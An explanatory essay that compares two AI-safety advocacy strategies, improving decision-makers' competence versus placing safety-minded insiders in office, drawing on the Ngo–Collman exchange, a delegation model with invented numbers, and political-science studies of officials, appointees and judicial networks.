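# Competent decision-makers or safety-minded insiders: which does more for AI safety?

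## What are the two routes, and who disagrees about them?

People who fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe disagree about how to influence the ministers, legislators, senior officials, company executives and board members who decide what to do about it. One route is to make these decision-makers more competent, whatever they now think of the danger, and to win wider trust for the people who warn of it. The other route, insider influence, relies on people who already share the concern ("safety-minded people" from here on) holding positions of authority in government or AI companies, or advising those who do.

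The disagreement was sharpest in July 2024, when Richard Ngo (2024), then at OpenAI, argued for the first route in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. The comments include a reply from Joe Collman, a researcher on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of AI catastrophe. Both men wrote in a personal capacity.

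### The AI safety community

Both men belong to the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders, campaigners and officials whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Much of it grew up around the online forum LessWrong and effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good. Some members helped found leading AI companies, while others want governments to stop those companies.

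Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether this is one community. One thought it odd to put people as different as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson in one group. Another pointed out that Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, could not even get money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian assuring a Muslim neighbour that he has no real connection with the Baptists. Ngo's argument is about how outsiders react, and an outsider sees overlapping groups that share friends, motives and many policies, even though their quarrels are real.

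The community worries most about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Nobody could learn from such a failure and try again, so precautions would have to come first. Some members also think little time remains. The earlier "bio-anchors" forecast gave a median of about thirty years until advanced AI, and many people have since moved to much earlier dates. Collman thinks that the method, even if one accepts it, gave an upper limit rather than a middle estimate. A commenter on *Richard Ngo's Shortform* argued that events had supported the fifth of forecasters who expected the earliest dates. The commenter belonged to that fifth and conceded that some of its members had given even odds of advanced AI by dates that have already passed.

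If time is short, placing a few sympathetic officials can look more practical than improving a whole government. This is one reason why people's disagreement about the two routes depends partly on their disagreement about how much time is left.

### Ngo's three claims

Ngo begins by calling the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its motive. His examples are raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and corporations, trying to control how AI systems get their values, favouring people who worry about AI risk when awarding jobs and grants, withholding research or trained models, and recruiting students. He does not call any of this wrong, and he accepts that getting anything done requires some of it.

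Ngo thinks the community seeks power more than most advocacy groups do. He argues that its members judge actions by their results, which makes power an obvious means. They also feel an unusual urgency and responsibility, many of them expect the rest of the world to act too late, and they focus on elites who share their motives. In the comments he added rapid growth as another reason. When a reader asked how he knew that the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society sought power any less, Ngo replied that he had only compared the community with most advocacy groups, and that movements differ in too many ways for a neat comparison of two. His claim is therefore a judgement based on general features and not on measurement. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on this comparison, because outsiders may resist a group that gains power even if other groups seek more.

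That resistance is his next claim. People are wary of anyone who appears to be gaining power, and they cannot inspect motives. Self-interested groups come with good arguments too. An outsider therefore has some reason to set the arguments aside and look at who would end up stronger. Ngo lists several kinds of backlash (opposition caused by an attempt to gain influence, as distinct from opposition to the policy itself):

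- public criticism of companies that do not release their models
- public criticism of billionaire funding
- journalism that treats AI safety as something like a conspiracy
- the question, from researchers in AI ethics, of whose values AI systems will follow
- an "accelerationist" movement that rallied around open-source AI

Commenters disputed some of these, and Collman doubted that more tact would have kept the accelerationists friendly. Ngo warns against giving bad publicity too much weight, since avoiding it is often worse than enduring it. He has said elsewhere that some of the movement's actions backfired and others succeeded.

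Finally, he expects strategies that depend on gaining power to become riskier as the stakes rise. People who took AI seriously early can turn money and contacts into much greater power if AI becomes as important as they expect. But once others see that control over AI matters, people who are very good at winning power struggles will compete for it, and the early advantage may then count for little. Will Aldred, commenting on Ngo's essay, drew the opposite lesson, that the community should get better at winning such struggles. He accepted that this would be uncooperative but thought it worth pursuing to some degree.

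### Legitimacy and competence

Ngo offers two remedies. One is to work on legitimacy, which a group has when outsiders, including those who disagree with it, accept that it may properly have a say. He suggests informing the public and building mechanisms that stop power over AI from becoming too concentrated.

The other route is to put competence first. Broad competence is the general ability of decision-makers to understand a confusing situation and respond sensibly, whatever they now think of AI risk. Ngo prefers this route, arguing that almost everyone stands to lose if AI displaces humanity, so most decision-makers already have an interest in a good outcome. Many of them now make predictable mistakes because they do not take very advanced AI seriously. As its abilities and dangers become less speculative, more of them will take it seriously, even if nobody selected them for their concern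 about it. On this view, whether an official is worried today matters less than whether they will cope with stress and confusion later.

This argument assumes that concern will spread before the important decisions are made, and that capable people who become concerned will have similar enough interests to roughly agree on what to do. If either assumption is wrong, a government could be full of capable officials who understand the problem too late, or who understand it but put something else first. Critics also question whether ordinary competence is enough for a problem this hard.

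Ngo later added a point that he thought might be the most important in practice. He criticised the idea that it is the community's job to "ensure" that things go well. He argued that people who need a plan that is sufficient by itself have to worry about everyone who might spoil it, and so start trying to control them. This provokes resistance, which then seems to justify more control. He would rather people made contributions that improve the odds *if* the wider world cooperates.

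### Collman's reply

Ngo had described his two remedies, putting competence first and putting legitimacy first, as ways of achieving goals with less power. A group that puts competence first tries less hard to install its own candidate, and a group that puts legitimacy first makes it harder to carry out its own ideas over other people's disagreement. Collman agreed that this would be desirable but expected neither remedy to help much. To reach the community's goals, he wrote, "we'll need something much closer to 'our' people in power". By "our" he meant people with a rare combination of properties, not just any member of the community, and he wanted legitimacy for the narrow part of the community that he thinks is correct.

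Ngo answered that mistaken estimates of doom had pushed pessimists like Joe Collman and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known thinker, to the view that only seeking power will work. He called this a cognitive bias, and added that people are especially prone to biases that make them overrate power. He had read an exchange between Collman and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, which appears in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*. Collman argued that most technical work on AI safety probably does more harm than good. He thinks that in the time available it will fix some failures but leave others that are fatal, and that this partial success will weaken the will to stop. Shah objected that by the same logic most safety work in other fields would have done harm, and that Collman's reasoning depends on already believing that technical work can't change the odds much.

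Collman said that his strategy and his estimate of the chance of doom both come from the same picture of the situation, rather than the strategy following from the estimate. He said the strategy responds to the reasons disaster seems likely. He also said that his own bias pushed him away from seeking power. He thought Ngo relied too heavily on comparisons with past cases, which may or may not resemble this one.

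Neither man could settle the matter this way. A bias towards power may be common among people, but that does not show that Collman's picture of AI is wrong, and in that exchange Ngo did not try to show that it was. If technical work will leave fatal failures behind, somebody has to be able to halt development, which naturally raises the question of who. There is less need for anyone to have that authority if Shah is right that technical work can lower the risk substantially.

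Collman also wants any power gained to come with constraints on its future use, which narrows the gap between them, though he admits that such strategies may be hard to find. A plan in which safety-minded people first gain control and later work out what to do with it struck him as "suspicious and icky", which is close to the reaction Ngo expects from outsiders.

Ngo and Collman disagree more about timing. In another comment, Collman wrote that his estimate of the chance of doom would hardly change if countries stopped racing each other but did not slow down until most decision-makers could see the need. Ngo's case for competence depends on decision-makers recognising that need, but Collman thinks they will do so too late to help. He made a similar point about a possible centralised AI project. He expects its direction to depend almost entirely on how it starts: who runs it, whom they appoint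 as deputies, and whether a mid-level participant who finds a reason to question the goals would gain or lose by raising it. On this view, competent people appointed now cannot be relied on to become concerned about safety later.

Asked elsewhere about gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, Collman said the likelier path was to persuade some broad group that already holds a lot of power collectively. He does not imagine a small group seizing command, though his talk of "our" people in power can suggest only replacing the powerful, not persuading them.

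### What counts as seeking power

Some readers objected to Ngo's central term, "power-seeking". One gave the example of someone who goes to a networking event hoping to find a job in housing policy. The reader argued that few people would mind this and that calling it power-seeking sounds absurd. The same reader suspected Ngo of switching between a strong claim, that nearly any gain in influence provokes resistance, and a weaker one, that certain ways of gaining influence have social downsides that the community underestimates.

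Ngo replied by comparing such acts to grains of sand, which make a heap only when there are enough of them. Going to one networking event is nothing much, but an Alice who takes every chance to pitch herself to the most powerful people she can find is seeking power. He also rejected the reader's more modest claim. He thought that a skilled individual can often avoid resistance, but that a movement cannot avoid it so easily, because the outcome itself provokes resistance and because the politically skilled people a movement must recruit will weaken its habits of honest inquiry. His position is now clearer but harder to defend, since it covers tactful gains as well as clumsy ones.

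A dispute about MIRI's old plans shows why the definition matters. As commenters recalled it, MIRI had hoped for a controllable AI just powerful enough to stop anyone from building a more dangerous one. Its defenders insisted that this was far from taking over the world. Ngo thought the distinction made little difference, because outsiders have no good way to check a promise to use enormous power narrowly. He also counts most proposals for AI safety regulation as structurally power-seeking, because they would let safety-minded people decide which models may exist. A defender of MIRI answered that asking the American government to act is different from acting oneself, since the person who asks gains hardly any power. That seems right for a citizen who writes to a senator, but it is less convincing for an organisation that expects to advise or staff the regulator it proposes.

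### The OpenAI objection

Other readers thought Ngo's employer mattered more than his vocabulary. His first version did not disclose his job, and he added a disclosure after a commenter complained. The commenter compared him to a tobacco company employee who gives anti-smoking campaigners useful advice but ought to say where he works, and did not accuse him of bad faith. The commenter also noted that OpenAI probably gains if the AI safety community has little influence.

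A second critic found the added statement too mild. The critic argued that OpenAI is trying to acquire more power than any company before it, and that much of what Ngo called power-seeking is other people trying to prevent that. Ngo does say in the essay that AI companies strongly seek power and that the public distrusts them for it. He set them aside because he thought the point was already familiar and that his advice was useful even against such rivals. An employer's interest gives readers a reason to ask what would happen if safety advocates held back and the companies did not, though it cannot show that an argument is false. The essay barely addresses that question.

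### Three questions in one dispute

The exchange treats three separate questions as one: who holds the post, how able that person is, and whether people outside accept the result. A safety-minded minister may be inept, a capable one may be indifferent to AI risk, and one who is both capable and worried may still lack the public trust to make a decision last.

Insider influence works through who holds the post. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an older Astral Codex Ten essay, makes the case for it in companies. The essay argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would most hurt those capable of shame, which it took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would hand the lead to firms that cared less about safety. It favored friendly relations and sympathetic staff instead. Scott Siskind, who writes as Scott Alexander, has also defended the general method. He argues that critics collect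 cases in which people kept quiet about something bad to preserve their influence, and that they should also count the good things people achieved by gaining influence within a system.

But pessimists about AI need not favour this method. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is as pessimistic as Collman and grants that AI company leaders are competent managers, but it would give them no veto over efforts to shut their work down. On that view, a safety-minded executive is no substitute for an authority outside the company. In 2026, Ngo also came to criticise safety researchers inside AI companies, though he started from very different premises.

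Ability is harder to separate from concern about AI risk than Ngo's remedy suggests. Lukas Gloor, another commenter on Ngo's essay, argued that people who do not take the risk seriously probably lack some important form of competence. He thought this inference was strong for machine-learning scientists and staff at AI companies, who know the technology, but much weaker for policy people in Washington. Ngo agreed, and replied that people who do take the risk seriously tend to lack a different form of competence. He thought that being good at taking very abstract ideas seriously usually trades off against being good at operating in complex, fast-moving environments, though he offered this as an impression, without data. Collman has a related worry that most people on his own side, who want caution, are cautious themselves, while the job calls for people who push effectively for a whole system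 to be cautious. Ngo and Collman both want able people in office, but they disagree about whether events can be relied on to make those people concerned.

Outside acceptance is the question a group can least answer for itself. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, calls for a coalition with broad appeal and contends that ordinary frustration with AI executives is more widespread than the community seems to realise. Protests with carefully hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if all the others do, attract only a limited number of people. A reader who later returned to *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* and rated it zero doubted that a more cooperative manner would secure acceptance either. The reader argued that almost any issue that becomes prominent in the United States also becomes partisan, and that AI safety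 cannot get laws passed without becoming prominent.

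## When is a competent official better than a safety-minded one?

Political scientists study the choice between a like-minded official and a more able one as a problem of delegation, in which a "principal", such as a legislature, must leave decisions to an "agent", such as the head of an agency. In the standard model, the principal's loss has two parts, one from the agent wanting a different result and one from the agent making mistakes.

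### Distance and error

Possible AI policies can be placed on a line from very lax to very strict. A group that wants to influence policy prefers one point on the line, and the official in charge aims at another, a distance *b* away. Nobody knows exactly what a policy will do, and staff may carry it out badly, so the result misses the official's target by some amount *e*. This model assumes that the errors lean neither strict nor lax, so they average zero. Their variance, *v*, is the average of *e*² and measures the error that remains after the official has used all the available information.

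Most such models take the group's loss to be the square of the distance between the policy it wanted and the one it got:

(*b* + *e*)² = *b*² + 2*be* + *e*²

The middle term averages zero because *e* averages zero, and the last term averages *v*, so the expected loss is *b*² + *v*.

Huber and McCarty, in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, split the loss in the same way. In their model, a result can miss the official's target by at most Ω in either direction, and small misses are more likely than large ones. The variance is Ω²/6, so doubling the largest possible miss quadruples this part of the loss. In their examples of ordinary administrative failure, a senior official sets clear rules for a pension but subordinates favour particular people, or the official limits imports of a product but agents at the docks let in too much. In AI policy, *v* also has to cover ignorance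 of the technology, because staff may carry out a required safety test perfectly and still learn nothing if it is the wrong test.

An ally wants exactly what the group wants. A more competent official who wants something else is still the better choice if *b*² is smaller than the ally's *v* minus the official's *v*.

An example with invented numbers shows how timing affects the comparison. Suppose the ally has *b* = 0 and *v* = 9, and the competent official has *b* = 4 and *v* = 1. New evidence about AI halves the competent official's *b* each year, in line with Ngo's premise that the risks will become less speculative.

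| When the decisive choice comes | Loss with the ally | Loss with the competent official |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0² + 9 = 9 | 4² + 1 = 17 |
| After one year | 0² + 9 = 9 | 2² + 1 = 5 |
| After two years | 0² + 9 = 9 | 1² + 1 = 2 |

The ally is better if the decisive choice comes now. The two are equally good if it comes in six months, when *b*² has fallen to 8, and the competent official is better if it comes in a year.

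The choice depends as much on how fast the official changes their mind as on when advanced AI will arrive. If *b* shrinks by only a fifth each year, the competent official needs about eighteen months to catch up. The ally may also learn. If a year in office cuts the ally's *v* from 9 to 4, the ally is still slightly ahead at the end of that year, with a loss of 4 against the official's 5. So the case for competence assumes that competent officials come to care about safety faster than safety-minded ones gain competence.

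### Winning the post

A group can rarely just choose between two available candidates. It has to campaign for one of them, and the campaign may fail. The value of campaigning therefore depends on who would otherwise hold the post and what they would do.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the post would go to an ordinary official who neither shares the group's aims nor understands AI, with *b* = 4 and *v* = 9. The expected loss is 25. Replacing this official with the ally cuts the loss to 9, a gain of 16. Teaching the official enough to bring *v* down to 1 cuts the loss to 17, a gain of 8. If the group has a 30% chance of placing its ally and a 60% chance of teaching the official, each effort cuts the loss by 4.8 on average.

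After a year of persuasive evidence, the ordinary official's *b* is 2 and the expected loss is 13. Placing the ally would now gain only 4, so a 30% chance of doing so is worth 1.2. Teaching still gains 8, so a 60% chance of it is worth 4.8. An ally is useful to the extent that other people would have aimed at something different, so evidence that persuades everybody makes allies less valuable without making knowledge less valuable.

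Backlash can turn the gain into a loss. Suppose a failed campaign annoys the official who gets the post, raising *b* from 4 to 5. The loss after a failure is then 34. With a 30% chance of success, the average loss is 26.5, worse than the 25 the group would have suffered by doing nothing. Even a successful campaign can annoy whoever takes over the post next and raise *b*.

### The ally principle and its exceptions

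If two candidates are equally able, *b*² + *v* is smaller for the one whose aims are closer. Political scientists call picking the ideologically closest agent the ally principle. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, notes that standard models support the principle when agents differ only in ideology, but that it can fail when they also differ in ability or are not fully informed. The principle is a good reason to prefer a safety-minded candidate to an equally capable indifferent one. It doesn't cover a safety-minded candidate who knows much less than the alternative, which is the case Ngo and Collman disagree about.

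The squared loss builds in a dislike of risk, but Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) found in *Spatial Models of Delegation* that surprisingly few results in the literature depend on risk aversion. Many more depend on the assumption that uncertainty is the same whatever policy the agent picks. That assumption is doubtful for AI, since a government can probably predict the effects of a small reporting rule better than those of a ban on large training runs. An ally who wants a drastic policy would then have a larger *v* than an equally able official who wants a modest one.

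The principle also looks different where the administration as a whole is weak. In *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, Huber and McCarty (2004) argue that officials with little capacity have less incentive to obey the law. Their book chapter explains that a law permits a range of results, and legislators can see the result but not what the official attempted. They may therefore punish an official who tried to obey but failed, while one who ignored the law may land inside the range by luck. Obedience therefore protects a clumsy official less than a skilled one. When the expected penalty is small, the furthest a law can move officials from their preferred action is inversely proportional to Ω, the largest possible gap between what an official attempts and what results.

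Competence has a second benefit that the simple formula leaves out. A clear law can bring a competent official who disagrees with it closer to what lawmakers want, but it has less effect on a less competent one. People who want strict rules on AI therefore have a reason to care how competent the agency applying them is, whatever its staff believe.

Jo points out that in the 2004 model the principal should give a distant agent more discretion, but would always do better with an ally, even when capacity is low. The same model is also discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve government in general. In *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform*, politicians with a weak bureaucracy have little incentive to reform it or other institutions, such as the courts, so the weakness tends to last.

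Jo's own exception arises because an official runs an organisation. In Jo's model, a subordinate makes the initial decision, and the boss can overturn it, but doing so takes time and effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group wants 0, the permanent staff want 4, and the boss will overturn only a decision more than 3 away from the boss's preference. A boss who wants 0 gets 3, because the staff go as far as they can without being overruled. A boss who wants −3 gets 0. The group therefore does better with a boss who is more extreme than it is, in the direction away from the staff. A boss who wants anything between 1 and 4 makes no difference, since the staff get 4. The published version, *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy*, still concludes that hierarchy alone is enough to undercut the ally principle.

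A minister sympathetic to AI safety may achieve little in a department whose staff see AI mainly as a source of economic growth. The staff could matter more than the minister if they prepare most decisions and the minister has time to reverse only a few.

Expertise can also work against the principal. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, describe a model in which a principal whose aims differ moderately from the agent's prefers to appoint an amateur. More simply, an incompetent official often just fails to change anything, whereas the formula treats incompetence as random error. If policy is already where the group wants it, an official who tries to move it by 4 and manages to move it by 1 does less harm than one who succeeds. For example, people who fear a race to build more powerful AI should not want the officials most eager for that race to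 become better at running it.

### What kind of competence?

Collman objects to Ngo that "prioritizing competence" leaves open what sort of competence the job requires. He doubts that being broadly competent and able to respond sensibly is a high enough bar for the most important decisions about AI. He also points out that people make predictable mistakes for reasons other than failing to take very advanced AI seriously, so an official who starts to take it seriously may still make other mistakes.

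Another of his objections to the idea that events will educate officials is that some risks may become much clearer while others stay hidden. An official who understands only the visible risks will not necessarily make safer decisions. The official's response may even look sensible to everyone, because people judge it by the risks they have noticed. For example, officials might learn a great deal from AI-assisted cyberattacks without learning whether a system that behaves well in tests will still do so once it has more power.

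The model can represent this by adding a separate amount to each official's *v* for hidden risks. Equal amounts would not change the comparison between the officials. But suppose hidden risks add 10 for the competent official and only 2 for the ally, because the ally has spent years thinking about failures that have not happened yet. The competent official's loss is then 15 after one year and 12 after two, while the ally's is 11 both times. The ally is still better after two years, even though the evidence has removed most of the difference in aims.

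Collman's objection therefore supports choosing the safety-minded candidate only if people who worry about AI also know something about the hidden risks. That seems plausible for someone who has studied loss of control closely, but much less plausible for someone who has only adopted the community's opinions. People who are wrong about hidden risks also don't find out from events, so a specialist who has spent ten years thinking about the wrong failure may be more confident than a newcomer without being more accurate.

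Visible evidence might even mislead a competent official. An official who handles fraud and cyberattacks well could conclude that the government has AI under control and that companies can safely go faster. Collman similarly argues that partial success in technical safety work weakens the will to stop. But handling smaller failures also gives officials practice, and it may leave them with powers and staff they can use against larger ones. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the hidden failures resemble the visible ones.

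### Errors that cannot be undone

Squared loss treats a policy that is three units too strict and one that is three units too lax as equally bad. But a government can usually lift a rule that is too strict, whereas one that is too lax could lead to a permanent loss of control over AI. Squared loss also lets a run of good years offset one very bad year, which is inappropriate if no years follow the bad one.

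The two officials can also be compared by their chance of causing disaster, assuming that disaster follows whenever policy ends up more than three units laxer than the group wants and that errors follow a bell curve. With the earlier invented numbers, the ally aims at the right point with a standard deviation of 3 (the square root of 9), which gives about a 16% chance of disaster. The competent official has a standard deviation of 1 but aims four units too lax, which raises the chance to about 84%.

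After a year, the competent official aims only two units too lax, and the chance of disaster falls to about 16%, the same as the ally's. By squared loss, the competent official is well ahead at this point, with 5 against the ally's 9. After two years, the competent official's chance of disaster is about 2%. If the margin for error is two units instead of three, the ally is still clearly safer after one year, with a 25% chance of disaster against the competent official's 50%.

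The direction of the disagreement now also matters. A competent official who aimed four units too strict would have almost no chance of causing disaster, although the formula would give the same loss of 17. A group worried mainly about irreversible failure could therefore accept an official who doesn't share all its views but is cautious for other reasons, such as distrust of large companies or concern about jobs, as long as that caution extends to the decisions that matter.

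Risk accumulates over repeated decisions. If each decision carries an independent 16% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in five decisions is about 58%. An official with those odds may be the best one available and still be far from good enough, which is roughly Collman's complaint about the bar. His complaint applies to the ignorant ally too, since sharing the group's aims did nothing to reduce that 16%. He wants people with a rare combination of properties, which in these terms would mean both a small *b* and a small *v*.

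The example also assumes the date of the decisive choice is fixed, but officials can sometimes postpone it. A year's delay would cut the competent official's chance of causing disaster from 84% to 16%. However, that official initially sees little reason to wait, while the ally sees the reason but may not know how to arrange a delay.

### When officials disagree with their leaders

There is good evidence from the United States on whether officials do worse work for leaders they disagree with. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They then studied more than 15,000 procurement officers, who buy services and construction for the government and handled over a million contracts. They compared each officer's contracts under a president of the officer's own party with those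 under a president of the other party, which removes any fixed difference in ability between officers.

Contracts cost on average 18.6% more than their initial value. When the officer and the president belonged to different parties, the overrun was larger by about 1% of the contract's initial value, or roughly 6% of the average overrun. Most of the effect came from contracts of $25,000 or more, where the difference was 1.8 percentage points and the average overrun was 28.2%. Spenkuch and colleagues found no clear effect on delays overall. Among longer contracts, delays were shorter by 4.3% of the average delay when the officer shared the president's party. The pattern was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

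The study tested other explanations. Officers at odds with the president did not get harder contracts or heavier workloads, and their results affected their promotions in the same way as other officers'. Morale was a more likely explanation. In surveys, federal employees who were politically aligned with the White House reported more effort and a stronger sense of their organisation's mission. This evidence is less certain because the surveys did not ask about party, so the study had to estimate it from each respondent's sex, minority status and department.

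In the model, this means *b* and *v* are not fully separate, because an official who disagrees with the mission makes somewhat larger errors. That favours the ally. But an effect of about 6% is far smaller than the ninefold difference in *v* in the invented example, and it would not change which official was better at any date.

The study applies only partly to AI. Its officers do familiar work with measurable results, and they disagree with the president about politics in general. The effect grew with the size and complexity of the contract, so it may be larger in AI policy, where officials have wide discretion. The study measures how hard people work at a task someone else has set, so it cannot show what an official who doubts the danger of AI would do when free to choose the task. The study mentions reports that staff at the Environmental Protection Agency resisted the first Trump administration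 by refusing to comply, leaking documents or leaving. Cost overruns would not capture such behaviour.

Ability also matters in the same line of work. In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2019) studied federal contracts for services and works, using deaths among particular types of employee to identify chance changes in a bureau's competence. More competent bureaus had shorter delays, lower overruns and fewer renegotiations, reductions that the researchers call economically important. Cooperation within the office appeared to explain much of the difference. This matters to anyone who wants one exceptional person in a key post, because it suggests that competence belongs partly to the office.

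### Appointees who run programmes

Procurement officers are mostly career civil servants, who keep their jobs when the president changes. Political appointees are more like safety-minded insiders, because a president chooses them at least partly for their loyalty or their views. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) compared the two kinds of manager using scores out of 100 that the George W. Bush administration gave to 614 federal programmes for their design, planning, management and results.

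Lewis found that programmes under appointed bureau chiefs scored 5 to 6 points lower than those under career officials, after allowing for each programme's type, size and political origins. That gap is enough to move a programme from the 10th percentile to the 5th, or from the 95th to the 90th. The appointees were better educated on average and had more experience of managing private organisations or charities, but the scores were related only to experience in the bureau and time in the job. About 71% of career managers had worked in their bureau before running it, compared with 25% of Senate-confirmed appointees. Career managers had been in post for an average of 38 months, compared with 20 months for Senate-confirmed appointees.

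The scores are a rough measure. Bush's own budget office gave them, and programmes that began under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower, which may reflect political preference. But such a bias would probably have favoured Bush's appointees, so it does not explain why they did worse. Appointees might also have received harder programmes, but Lewis tested for this and found no sign that it distorted the result. He found no reliable difference, however, when he used the administration's broad grades, such as "adequate" and "effective", instead of the numerical scores and included all his controls.

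A more basic limit is that the scores measure how well a manager ran a programme, not whether the programme moved in the direction the president wanted. They are some evidence about *v* but almost none about *b*. A president might gladly accept a management score 5 points lower for a programme that pursues the right goal.

Later work suggests that the reason for an appointment matters. *Presidential patronage makes for bad managers* (2013), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, reports Gallo and Lewis's findings on 1,016 programmes. Those run by people from the president's campaign or party scored lower than those run by other appointees or by career officials. If a group places someone in a post because they have been a reliable member, that person is more like the campaign workers than like the other appointees.

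For AI, Lewis's results count against bringing in an outsider with the right views who leaves after a year and a half, but not against a safety-minded person who has spent ten years in the department, because bureau experience and long tenure were associated with better scores. However, a group that expects the decisive choices within a few years cannot wait ten years. An outside specialist may be at less of a disadvantage in a new AI agency, where nobody has much experience of the bureau.

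### The Federalist Society

The Federalist Society, an American network of conservative and libertarian lawyers that began in law schools in the early 1980s, is the best-known modern example of placing people who share a set of beliefs in government. Republican presidents from George H. W. Bush to Donald Trump relied on it heavily to choose judges, according to UMass Amherst (2025), and all six of the Republican-appointed justices then on the Supreme Court were affiliated with it. According to an article on the website of the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, at least 28 of the 58 lower-court nominees Trump had announced early in his first term were current or former members. Many of the government lawyers who vetted the nominees had also been members.

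*How the conservative Federalist Society will affect the Supreme Court for decades* (Salem Interactive Media's copy) describes Paul Collins and Tim Komatsu's study of almost 25,000 votes by Supreme Court justices from 1986 to 2023. Justices affiliated with the Society voted more consistently for the conservative side, even after the researchers controlled for broader measures of each justice's ideology. Collins and Komatsu contrast them with David Souter, whom George H. W. Bush appointed in 1990 and who had no connection with the Society. Souter often voted with the liberal justices, and in 1992 he voted to uphold abortion rights.

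Nobody knows an appointee's true aims in advance, as Souter's case shows, and the worked example ignored this uncertainty. If an apparent ally's *b* is zero on average but has a standard deviation of 3, the ally's expected loss in the example rises from 9 to 18, slightly more than the competent official's at the start. A network that has watched someone argue and work for twenty years can reduce that uncertainty. *The Influence of Federalist Society Affiliation on Senator Voting* (Bird, King and McGee, 2025) describes affiliation as an informative signal that senators can use with little effort. However, Oregon State University's textbook *Actors in the Judicial Process* cites research in which affiliation made a negligible difference to a nominee's chance of confirmation before 2017.

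The Society's own effect is harder to establish. Few justices serve at any time, and every recent Republican appointee is affiliated with the Society, so the unaffiliated Republican appointees mostly come from an earlier period when the party was different. A Republican president in 2017 might have found equally conservative judges without the Society's help.

The lower courts offer more cases, and the results there are mixed. The same textbook reports that on the appeals courts, Society members were more conservative than other Republican nominees in areas such as searches and seizures. But *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?* (Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler, 2026) found that three-judge panels with Trump appointees did not reach more conservative outcomes than panels with other Republican appointees, although individual Trump appointees did vote more conservatively. Not all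 Trump appointees belong to the Society, so this is only indirect evidence about it. It does show that changing who sits on a body can alter votes without altering many decisions. The same may happen when a company's board gains one sympathetic director.

Courts suit this strategy unusually well. A federal judge serves for life, and the judge's vote takes effect without a department to carry it out, so Jo's problem of resistant staff hardly arises. A president and a Senate majority who want the same kind of judge can fill the post. Few of these conditions hold for AI. Ministers and agency heads leave after a few years, depend on their staff, and have to understand a technology that keeps changing.

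The Society also had a large pool of candidates. When many lawyers share a judicial philosophy, a president can insist on both that philosophy and the usual professional credentials, and has little need to choose between *b* and *v*. The AI safety community is small and young, so it faces a harder trade-off. The trade-off could ease if more safety-minded people built careers in government, but the Society took about four decades to go from law school chapters to a majority of the Supreme Court.

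## Does informing or training decision-makers change what they decide?

Ngo's preferred route works only if people already in office can learn. Researchers have tested this in several countries, mostly with officials who deal with taxes, schools or court cases. Some of the training worked well, but whether training works depends on how success is defined.

An official who reads an email or goes to a talk may then state a different belief, sign a campaign's statement, or make a different decision. People who run courses and campaigns tend to measure attention, stated beliefs or signatures rather than decisions, because decisions take longer and have many causes.

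What the official learned also matters. A mayor who learns to tell good studies from bad ones should make better decisions on many subjects, not just on a tax policy she has been told works. Ngo's argument for broad competence depends on that general ability.

### From evidence to decisions

Mayors in Brazil changed a policy after a 45-minute talk. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with a national association of municipalities that was holding a convention for mayors. They invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and did not invite another 937. The speaker explained how researchers evaluate policies and reviewed studies of how much the letters increased payment. About 38% of the invited mayors attended.

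Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. The letters were being sent by 32% of municipalities in the uninvited group, and attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points. This increase applies only to mayors who attended, so an organisation that invited 100 mayors could expect about 38 to attend and about four more municipalities to send the letters.

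The comparison group makes this strong evidence that the talk changed mayors' decisions. Without it, the association could have credited the talk for every mayor who attended and later sent letters, although many of them would have sent letters anyway.

However, the talk had no effect on the use of another common tax policy, financial incentives for paying on time, so the mayors don't seem to have become keener on tax collection in general. Hjort and colleagues also accept that a recommendation without any research behind it might have had a similar effect. Reminder letters are cheap and simple, and a Brazilian mayor has the authority to send them, whereas rules for frontier companies (those building the most capable AI models) cost those companies money, and few officials can impose them alone.

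The same researchers ran a separate experiment on beliefs with 764 officials, mainly mayors, from 579 municipalities. Each official estimated how much an early-childhood programme would improve children's test scores, and could then give up lottery tickets for a trip to the United States to see the result of a real study. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most of those who saw a result moved their estimate towards it, but about a quarter did not change theirs. Officials who came to expect more from the programme would also pay more for practical advice on running it. The experiment measured stated beliefs within minutes of showing the results, and did not require anyone to start a programme.

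American cities have had better evidence than the Brazilian mayors but have often failed to use it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to public services. In a typical trial, a city department sent some residents a reworded letter or email, for example about unpaid fines, and checked whether more of them responded. City staff had helped design the wording, so they had no reason to dismiss the results as other people's research from elsewhere. When the researchers asked two to six years later, the cities were using the new wording in only 20 cases (27%).

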